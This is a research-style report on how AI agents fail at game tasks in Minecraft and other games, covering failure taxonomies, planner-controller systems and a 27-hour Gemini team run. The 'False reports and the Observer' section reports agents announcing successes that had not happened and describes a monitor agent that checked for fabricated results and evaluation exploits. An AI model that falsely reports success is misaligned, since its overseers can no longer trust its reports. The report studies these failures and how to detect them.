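The two sets of categories don't match. A navigation failure in *MineExplorer* could be a failure of perception, action or memory in *GameWorld*. Sorting failures by when they happen makes them easier to compare. Between reading a request and stopping, an agent can:

1. ignore the instruction
2. choose the wrong target
3. fail to find the target
4. botch the action
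5. fail to recognise that it has finished
6. report a success that didn't happen.

This order also helps a tester, who can work through the list and change one thing at a time.

The caption-trained VPT clearly ignored instructions at the crafting window, where naming a different item had no significant effect. A single attempt wouldn't have shown this, because an agent that makes a stone pickaxe instead of a wooden one may be ignoring the instruction or may have misinterpreted the word "wooden". A tester can distinguish these by restarting from the same situation with a different instruction. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent is ignoring the instruction. If it changes but the agent still goes for the wrong thing, the problem is its choice of target.

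### When STEVE-1 punches the wrong animal

Lifshitz and colleagues list overgeneralising among STEVE-1's most common mistakes, such as punching the nearest animal instead of a cow. They relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a similar but wrong goal, as VPT may do when it attacks a villager instead of a tree trunk. STEVE-1 has the skills to find, reach and punch an animal, but it fails to distinguish a cow from, say, a pig.

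That difference could disappear at several points. Lifshitz and colleagues think STEVE-1's ability to generalise comes from MineCLIP, the network that turns clips into goals. If MineCLIP gives nearly the same vector to a clip of a cow and a clip of a pig, the policy can't use it to distinguish which animal the user meant. Or the vectors may differ enough, but the policy may have learned to respond only to what they have in common. STEVE-1 also receives a small, blurry image, in which a distant cow may look much like a distant pig. And since VPT hunts animals without instructions, some of the punching may come from VPT's existing behaviour.

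The same tendency to generalise is often useful. Lifshitz and colleagues believe it helps STEVE-1 follow visual instructions when the exact items or blocks in a clip are missing from the agent's surroundings, which happens frequently. If a user's clip shows someone chopping down an oak but the agent is in a birch forest, the user would probably want it to chop down a birch, though that would be a mistake if an oak were nearby.

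Lifshitz and colleagues also noticed that STEVE-1 made this kind of mistake less often after training on more data. In their one example, the less-trained agent punched the air when asked to punch a tree. This differs from the case of the cow, because the agent copied the movements without going to the tree, rather than confusing the tree with something similar. More data also meant longer training, so either could have caused the improvement. The researchers call for closer measurement.

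A direct test could place a cow and a pig at equal distances from the agent, swap their positions between attempts, and request each animal equally often. The score would be

D = P(punches the cow | asked for the cow) − P(punches the cow | asked for the pig)

D would be 0 for an agent that always goes for the nearest animal and 1 for an agent that always picks the right one. With 100 attempts per instruction, the margin of error would be at most about 0.14. If more training reduces the problem, D should be higher in versions of STEVE-1 saved later in training.

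To separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, researchers could train one version on all the recordings and another on a quarter of them, repeating the smaller set so that both train for equally long. They could also run the test with the cow removed. If D rises and the agent still punches the pig when there is no cow, it has learned when to substitute. If it stops punching the pig even when there is no cow, the extra training has also removed the useful kind of generalisation.

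Because both animals start in view, this test also rules out the next kind of failure, in which the agent has a target but can't find it.

### Searching for the target

Newer models are much better at finding their way around Minecraft. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could visit two to twelve places in a given order, in Minecraft reconstructions of real locations such as Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and the older Claude Opus 5 completed 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. The agents had a map that marked the destinations and could write short programs to control their movements, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from *MineExplorer*.

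Even with the map, agents did not reach the first stop in more than half of the failed attempts. On tasks they failed, Opus 5.5 still visited about 47% of the stops, while Astra, which tended to fail early, visited only about 24% (calculated from their average scores).

"Not found" can mean several things. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) studies simulated agents that search buildings for a named kind of object, and sorts their failures with written rules. Sometimes the agent explores steadily and never finds the object, and sometimes the object comes into view but the agent doesn't notice it or can't get to it. The rules use measurements such as how much of the object is visible and how far away it is, and they agreed with human labels more than 80% of the time.

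A tester can do something similar in a game by recording whether the target ever appeared on screen. The tester can also restart the agent with the target directly in front of it. If the agent now succeeds, the original problem was finding the target. If it still fails, it may not recognise the target or may be unable to carry out the action.

### People run out of time, agents search badly

In the tests on unfamiliar games, agents typically failed because they explored poorly, while people typically ran out of time. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many failures had each cause.

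The results from *MineExplorer* fit this pattern. When Opus 4.6 completed a task, it took an average of 73 steps, or about seven seconds of game time. Tasks it didn't complete early were usually still incomplete at the three-minute limit. A longer limit would probably have led to few additional completions, because the model already had plenty of time to search.

*GameWorld* limits the number of actions rather than the time, which removes much of the pressure on people to be quick. Even its novice player completed more than twice as many tasks as any model. This is consistent with time pressure being people's main handicap, although the games were also easier to control than a 3D survival game.

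As a result, a person and an agent with the same success rate may need different kinds of help. Researchers could test whether marking the target on a map helps agents more than extra time does.

### Botched actions and missed endings

An agent can fail by choosing the wrong target or by failing to act on the right one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, describes an agent called Fara making both errors. Fara found the right answer on the programming site Stack Overflow and tried to upvote it, but clicked on a block of code instead of the button. In another task, it had to star the most-copied code repository in a particular programming language. It failed to filter the list by language, then accurately clicked the star on the wrong repository.

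Both attempts would count as failures, but the first needs better aim and the second needs a better search. The study therefore scores finding the target and acting on it separately. The same approach works in games. An agent asked to attack a cow might successfully attack a pig, which is an error in choosing the target, or swing at the cow and miss, which is an error in carrying out the action.

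Evaluators can use the game's internal state to tell a botched action from a failure to recognise completion. Suppose an agent is asked for one piece of coal and keeps hitting rocks. If its inventory is empty, the mining isn't working, but if it already has the coal, it hasn't recognised that the task is finished. The attempt in *GameWorld* that stopped at 90% is a different case, because the task was still incomplete.

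In one failure from the ObjectNav study, the agent sees the object, approaches it and then goes past instead of ending the task. To catch similar behaviour, Google DeepMind requires SIMA 2 to keep still after some tasks. This failure can undo a success for the user, as when an agent told to stand beside a campfire arrives and then wanders off.

The opposite mistake is to declare success too early. Some of the ObjectNav agents stopped searching after a reasonable amount of exploration, even though no target was in sight. Stopping is how these agents signal that they have found the object, so this amounts to a false report. Language models can also generate false reports of success in text, as one did during a long attempt to defeat Minecraft's Ender Dragon.

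*Mine Odyssey* separates these two mistakes by requiring an agent to submit a claim when it is done, up to three times, while a separate program tracks its position. An agent that has visited every stop but never submits a claim hasn't recognised that it is finished, but if it submits one with stops still to visit, the claim is false. A false claim may be an honest mistake, so a tester should also check whether the agent's own screenshots showed that something was missing.

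### Can one failure have several causes?

A failed attempt from *MineExplorer* shows that failures are hard to sort because a single attempt can contain several kinds. Opus 4.6 was instructed to mine coal and trade it with a villager for an iron helmet. About two seconds in, it botched the mining and got no coal. It left without noticing that the coal was missing, and later lost its way.

A rater could classify this failure as navigation or action, depending on whether they go by how the attempt ends or how it starts. Navigation may therefore be the largest category in *MineExplorer* partly because lost agents are easy to spot. Counting missed milestones rather than failed attempts could also increase navigation's share, since an agent that gets lost early may miss all the later milestones too.

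Several recent studies have rules for such cases. In *AgentRx* (2026), which examines agents outside games, annotators mark every mistake in an attempt, then identify the earliest one from which the agent never recovers. By this rule, the missing coal would be the critical failure, because without it the agent had nothing to trade.

*RoboQuest* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that control robots, and checks the possible causes in a fixed order. If a robot never finds one object and drops another, these count as two failures with different causes. Across GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, failed physical actions accounted for only 19% to 23% of failures, and disturbing the scene for another 7% to 13%. In the other 64% to 72%, the agents had not gathered the evidence they needed or had made the wrong decision. These models are much newer than those in *MineExplorer*, and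 they too went wrong more often before acting than while acting.

Another option is to allow several labels per failure. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a language model labelled the failures of agents playing simple puzzle and maze games. Conflicting judgements about the state of the game appeared in 85.0% of failures, actions that didn't pursue the assigned subgoal in 31.1%, and a lack of ability in 8.4%. The first two labels can apply to the same failure, but the third applies only when neither of the others does. Since the percentages add up to 124.5%, at least 24.5% of the failures must have had both of the first two causes, an overlap that would have been hidden if each failure had been given a single cause.

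### Agreement between raters

Raters may also disagree about what they saw. *MineExplorer*'s annotators followed a tutorial and reviewed uncertain cases in a second round, but the researchers don't report how often the annotators agreed. In *MobileWeave* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, two researchers independently sorted 50 failed attempts and chose the same category for 90% of them.

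Some of that agreement would happen by chance, particularly if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two researchers had a κ of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This κ implies that they would have agreed on about 29% of the attempts by chance alone.

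They also compared their labels with those of GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with one of them 94% of the time and with the other 96%. The two people disagreed on five attempts, and the model disagreed with one of them three times and with the other twice. It must therefore have agreed with one of them on each of those five attempts and with both on all the others. This is a good result for automatic sorting, but the attempts were in phone apps, which leave a clear record of screens and taps. Agreement may be lower for game videos, where a rater has to guess whether an agent is searching for something or wandering.

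### How the choice of tasks shapes the result

Even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't make the results general. *MineExplorer* removed tasks that need specialist knowledge, which excluded most cases in which an agent fails because it doesn't know a recipe. Its annotators also judged each scene while watching Opus 4.6 attempt it, which may have influenced which scenes they kept. *GameWorld* pauses the game while the model thinks, so slow thinking rarely causes a failure. *Mine Odyssey* removes hostile creatures and includes only journeys as tasks, so no agent can fail by losing a fight.

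A cause's share of failures can mislead when models improve. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 attempts, 40 because it gets lost and 10 because it botches the action. Botched actions then make up 20% of its failures. If a new version gets lost only 20 times but still botches the action 10 times, that share rises to 33%. Reporting each cause as a share of all attempts avoids this problem, because botched actions would stay at 10%.

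## Long goals: chained instructions, planners and one complete run of Minecraft

Most of the instructions so far ask for something that takes seconds or a few minutes. Building a house or making a diamond pickaxe takes much longer and involves many smaller tasks in a particular order. A user can give the agent just the final goal and leave the steps to it, or a person or program can divide the goal into steps and give the agent one at a time.

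### Giving STEVE-1 one step at a time

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on two tasks, building a tower and making wooden planks, with short video clips as instructions. When the model received only a clip of the final task, its success rate was close to zero. They also tried prompt chaining, in which the model receives a clip of an earlier step before the clip of the final task. STEVE-1 built a tower in 50% of attempts when the first clip showed someone collecting dirt, and made planks in 70% when the first clip showed log collection.

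Only the instructions differed, so STEVE-1 already had the skills, but it didn't plan ahead to collect the blocks it needed for building. This may be because its training goals were never more than ten seconds ahead, and collecting enough dirt for a tower usually takes longer.

In these experiments, the researchers did the planning. They knew that a tower needs blocks, put the instructions in order and chose how long each would last. They switched instructions after a fixed number of steps, regardless of what the agent had done. An agent that spent the first period stuck in a pond would still have received the tower clip, even though it had no dirt to build with.

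Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that a chain succeeds only if every step does. If the two steps of the tower task were independent and equally reliable, each would have succeeded about 71% of the time, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. Consistent with their suggestion, chained prompts worked steadily better as the model trained for longer and its separate skills improved, while giving only the final goal continued to work badly.

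### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, it completes ten in a row only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. SIMA 2's sequential tests work this way, because one failed instruction fails the whole sequence.

Now suppose the agent can try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%.

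This improvement depends on three assumptions: the attempts are independent, the agent can always try again after a failure, and the agent notices when it has failed. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is false but each attempt still has a 90% chance of success.

| Conditions | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 90% | 35% |
| Three attempts, all assumptions true | 99.9% | 99% |
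| Three attempts, but one failure in five ends the run | 97.8% | 80% |
| Three attempts, but the agent misses half of its failures and moves on | 94.7% | 58% |
| Three attempts, but whatever caused the first failure also causes the next two | 90% | 35% |

The last row describes an agent that looks for wood in a desert. Trying again won't help, because it needs a different plan. For long tasks, then, noticing a failure and changing the plan, which a timer cannot do, can matter as much as getting each step right the first time.

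### Planners that issue instructions

Several Minecraft systems from 2023 gave this job to a language model. In DEPS ("describe, explain, plan and select"), the language model writes a plan, and when a step fails, it explains the failure and revises the plan. Voyager has a language model write short programs that control the player, and saves the working ones in a library for reuse. JARVIS-1 adds a memory of earlier plans and the situations in which they worked. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) points out that the long tasks in this line of research mostly ended at diamond tools or similar items.

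Google DeepMind built a planner-controller system of this kind with SIMA 2 as the controller, the part that presses the keys. SIMA 2 has to react quickly, so it runs on the small Flash-Lite model. The planner is Gemini Pro, which is slower but better at reasoning. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video and writes an instruction for SIMA 2. It also writes a summary for its own next turn, which lets it track a task for longer than SIMA 2's short memory allows.

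Google DeepMind demonstrates the combination in three tasks. In the first, the user supplies a diagram of how to build a campfire. The system works out the steps, collects wood and stone, finds the campfire in the build menu and places it.

In the second, the user begins with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The system then goes left when told to go right, and equips the item with the highest key number when told to equip the one with the lowest. Presumably Gemini Pro reverses each request and SIMA 2 carries out an ordinary instruction. Some of these requests are weak tests, since an agent that ignored "Jump" would also stay on the ground. Equipping the highest-numbered item is better evidence, because doing nothing wouldn't produce that result.

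In the third task, a guessing game, the user thinks of an object in the game world, and the system explores, asks questions and uses the answers to decide where to look next.

SIMA 2 alone tends to follow the current instruction and make little use of earlier ones, so the second and third tasks show something new. The demonstrations show that combining SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro can work. But Google DeepMind gives no success rates for any of the three tasks and no results for SIMA 2 without Gemini Pro, so we can't tell how often the combination works or how much the planner adds.

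### What can go wrong between planner and controller

A planner may give an instruction that the controller can't carry out. A language model that has learned from text that water turns lava into obsidian may tell an agent to get obsidian when the agent can't use a bucket. Unless the controller can report the problem, as SIMA 2 could, the planner has to detect the lack of progress. If it repeats the instruction, the extra attempts achieve nothing, as with the search for wood in a desert.

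Adding a planner can make a system more sensitive to the user's wording, as in the CrafText experiments.

A planner can also mark a step as complete when it isn't. Suppose it issues an instruction to collect wood, registers that a log has broken and moves on to planks, but the log rolled into a river and never reached the inventory. Crafting planks then fails, and so does every later step that needs them. HiSTEVE's separate detector for finished subtasks could catch such an error. Google DeepMind lists checking whether a goal has been met among SIMA 2's weaknesses on very long tasks.

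Delay is another risk, because the controller keeps following the last instruction until the planner's next turn, even if a monster appears in the meantime. If the planner's summary contains a mistake, such as wrongly recording that the agent filled a chest, the planner may rely on that mistake for the rest of the game.

Training both parts together is also difficult. *Lumine* notes that in similar systems for robots, each part has to adapt to the other while the other is still changing.

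When a system uses a planner, the planner may misinterpret the user's request, or the controller may not follow the plan. A tester measuring control can tell these failures apart by writing the correct steps by hand and giving them directly to the controller. If the controller then succeeds, the fault was in the plan.

### One model that plans and acts

The agent in *Lumine* avoids the handover by using one model for both jobs. The model has seven billion parameters, receives the screen five times a second and writes out its reasoning only when the situation seems to need it. It keeps up to 20 recent steps as short-term memory and its earlier reasoning as long-term memory.

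This agent completed a five-hour storyline in Genshin Impact in real time, about as efficiently as people do. It also finished the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours, and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves, without any training on either game.

Using the screen, keyboard and mouse for that long is a considerable achievement, but it is weaker evidence of control than the length suggests. Story games remove much of the need to plan, because they display the next objective and usually mark where to go. Many people also follow the story when they play, so the agent may have learned this as a default behaviour. The last four hours of the Genshin Impact storyline were missing from its reasoning examples but not from the gameplay it learned from. The agent also completed a one-hour mission in a region entirely absent from its training, which is better evidence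 that it can pursue unfamiliar objectives.

### Four Gemini agents and one goal

Minecraft doesn't list objectives, so an agent pursuing a distant goal has to find the steps itself. Players usually take "beating" the game to mean killing the Ender Dragon. In 2022, the MineDojo paper listed this among its "moonshot" goals for an agent that starts with nothing.

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues described a team of four AI agents, running on Gemini 4 Argon, that completed a run of Minecraft in a new, randomly generated world. The agents were given a note about the team and one paragraph of instructions about the game. That paragraph gave the objective, allowed any method within the rules of survival mode and included the words "the players decide how to share the work". No person gave them further instructions during the run.

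These agents used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model rather than a behaviour foundation model, and played by writing code instead of working from the screen. Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one that walks to a place and mines all the iron nearby. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, ran the program and returned text about the player's position, health and inventory, along with any errors. The agent then wrote the next program. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds, and each player had one running only about 40% of the time. The agents spent the rest of the time reading results, thinking and writing while the game continued.

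This interface removes most of the difficulties agents such as SIMA 2 face. Mineflayer's route-finding plugin handles the walking. Programs can also read information no player can see, including ore behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. Faldor and colleagues say playing from the screen "remains much harder".

The agents also didn't have to discover the game for themselves, because Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. They had a web search tool but probably didn't use it to look up a guide, since none of their programs used the internet and they never mentioned a web source in chat.

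### Twenty-seven hours

To reach the dragon, a player needs twelve Eyes of Ender, which open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives. Each eye requires a pearl from a creature called an Enderman and powder from another called a blaze, which lives in the Nether, a fiery second world.

The agents used the player names janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame. Ten minutes in, janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, and within a minute auratian answered with a different one. The four agents soon settled into roles anyway. One gathered food, one made tools, one dug for diamonds and one prepared the portal to the Nether, which they lit after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

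To collect pearls, three of the agents built shelters two blocks high. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it but is too tall to fit under the low ceiling, so the agents could attack it safely. They had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. The powder took longer to collect. At one point janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it, and a fireball from another monster destroyed a pile of dropped items.

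The portal to the End lies underground in a place that differs from world to world. A thrown eye flies towards it, which gives a direction but no distance. Two throws from different places give two lines, and janesick wrote a program to calculate where they cross:

(x₁, z₁) + t₁(u₁, w₁) = (x₂, z₂) + t₂(u₂, w₂)

Here (x, z) is the position of each throw on the map and (u, w) is its direction of flight. The equation holds for both map coordinates, so it can be solved for the two unknown distances, t₁ and t₂. The calculated position was 1.3 km from the team's village and 43 m from the real portal.

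On the way there, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. A player who dies in Minecraft starts again elsewhere and drops everything they were carrying, and the items soon vanish. Two agents told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. The team opened the portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

The fight took nearly 14 more hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It also worked out that the agents could reach them by stacking dirt beside each pillar, then climb up and punch the crystal. Destroying all ten took 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later, 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. The agent bulicame struck the last blow when it had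 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

What the crystals do is common knowledge among players, and Gemini 4 Argon's training data almost certainly included it. The team still fought for hours before acting on it, so a model can have a relevant fact and not use it when it is needed.

### How a run with 605 deaths succeeded

The agents ran 2,783 programs before the win, and 22% of them ended in an error. If a single error had ended the run, the team would have had less than a 1% chance of completing 20 programs. The agents also died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes for each player.

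The run therefore depended on recovering from failures, as in the calculation with three attempts per step. A failed program wasted little more than time, and the player respawned after dying. Easy difficulty helped, because monsters do less damage than on higher settings and hunger can't kill a player. The game server also failed six times and restarted from a recent save each time.

The agents took steps to make failures less likely to recur. They kept notes in a shared memory, which survived when an agent had to shorten its own record of the session. After 19 minutes, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four agents used a function that fixes it, in 655 programs in total. Code from a program that had run out of time could also keep controlling the player, a problem similar to the planner's outdated instruction. The agents wrote a counter that stops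 this leftover code and used it in 1,519 programs.

### False reports and the Observer

Recovery also requires knowing that something has failed. Faldor and colleagues twice describe agents reporting successes that hadn't happened, which is the last of the six kinds of failure in the previous section.

In one case, a program written by auratian announced a success in the chat. Two minutes later auratian withdrew the claim and explained that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had posted the message without checking whether the task had worked. In the other case, one second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder. A teammate, gyldenia, spotted the contradiction within three minutes.

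A team has an advantage because one agent can check another's claims against its own information. The agents' general instructions also told them to verify their results and report honestly, so the corrections weren't entirely spontaneous. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many false reports there were or how many went uncorrected, so two good examples can't show how reliable the checking was.

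A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the session without playing. Its job was to compare the players' claims with the recorded events before repeating them in a live report. It also looked for invented results and attempts to exploit flaws in the evaluation. It could step in if the equipment broke down, but not to change the players' strategy. The Observer reported no such exploits, and neither did the researchers, who reviewed a sample of the records.

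The Observer runs on the same model as the players, so it could make the same mistakes. But the game server separately recorded that bulicame had earned "Free the End", the award Minecraft gives for killing the dragon, and none of the agents' programs used a server command that could have faked the award.

### What one success says about goals, reliability and control

The run shows that a team of AI agents can pursue a single written goal for more than a day. Much of what the agents did makes sense only in view of that goal, such as calculating the position of a portal, which isn't needed to gather food or build a base. They kept pursuing the goal through hundreds of deaths, and they seem to have recognised when they had reached it. They ran about 100 programs an hour before the win but only 56 in total during the remaining day or so of the session, though they may have slowed down for other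 reasons.

This one win is very little evidence of reliability. It came on the first launch that Faldor and colleagues tried, so they didn't pick it from a series of failures. But with one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the lower end to 69%. The four players' use of the model up to the win cost about $520 at the introductory price, so ten runs would cost around $5,200, which is not much for a research laboratory.

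The run also didn't test control, because every agent had the same goal throughout. The coding agents needed an instruction to play Minecraft at all, but killing the dragon is also the goal that a model would most expect a player to have. Faldor and colleagues could start the same team in the same world with a less usual goal, such as opening the portal to the End without ever going through it. They could also change the goal after ten hours, when the shared memory would be full of plans for the dragon, and count how many programs the agents ran before dropping those plans.

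### Other long runs in 2026

Two other projects had reported killing the dragon in September. One used a single agent running on Claude Opus 5, which played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made tools for Minecraft. The other combined a planner with a model that selects actions. It played in a fixed world that speedrunners use, on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most monsters. Faldor and colleagues mention both projects and stress that their own agents had neither ready-made tools nor a chosen world. The three runs differ too much to show which system is better.

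NetHack, a dungeon game with simple text graphics, is a harsher test of recovery because death ends the game. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won it on 21 September after 37,140 turns. The model had written its own software for playing and was allowed to consult the game's source code. It came close on its first attempt and won on its third. We can't infer a success rate of one in three from this, because the attempts may have differed and stopped mattering once one had succeeded. But surviving for 37,140 turns requires avoiding fatal mistakes, whereas the Minecraft team could make hundreds of them and keep playing.

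Other players have found different ways to avoid making the model react to a moving picture. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes an agent that cleared a starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. It read data sent by the game server and files of quest information instead of the screen. Notebookcheck reports that in a run of the 3D puzzle game Portal, the game was paused whenever GPT-6 Astra was reasoning. Like the dragon run, these runs are good evidence of planning, but they don't test whether an agent could do the same with a live screen and a keyboard.

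Success rates over many complete games are rarer. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) gives some for a card game in which the player climbs a tower full of monsters. Leading models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest. Minecraft is a very different game, but such a large gap is a reason not to assume the Gemini team would also succeed on Hard difficulty.
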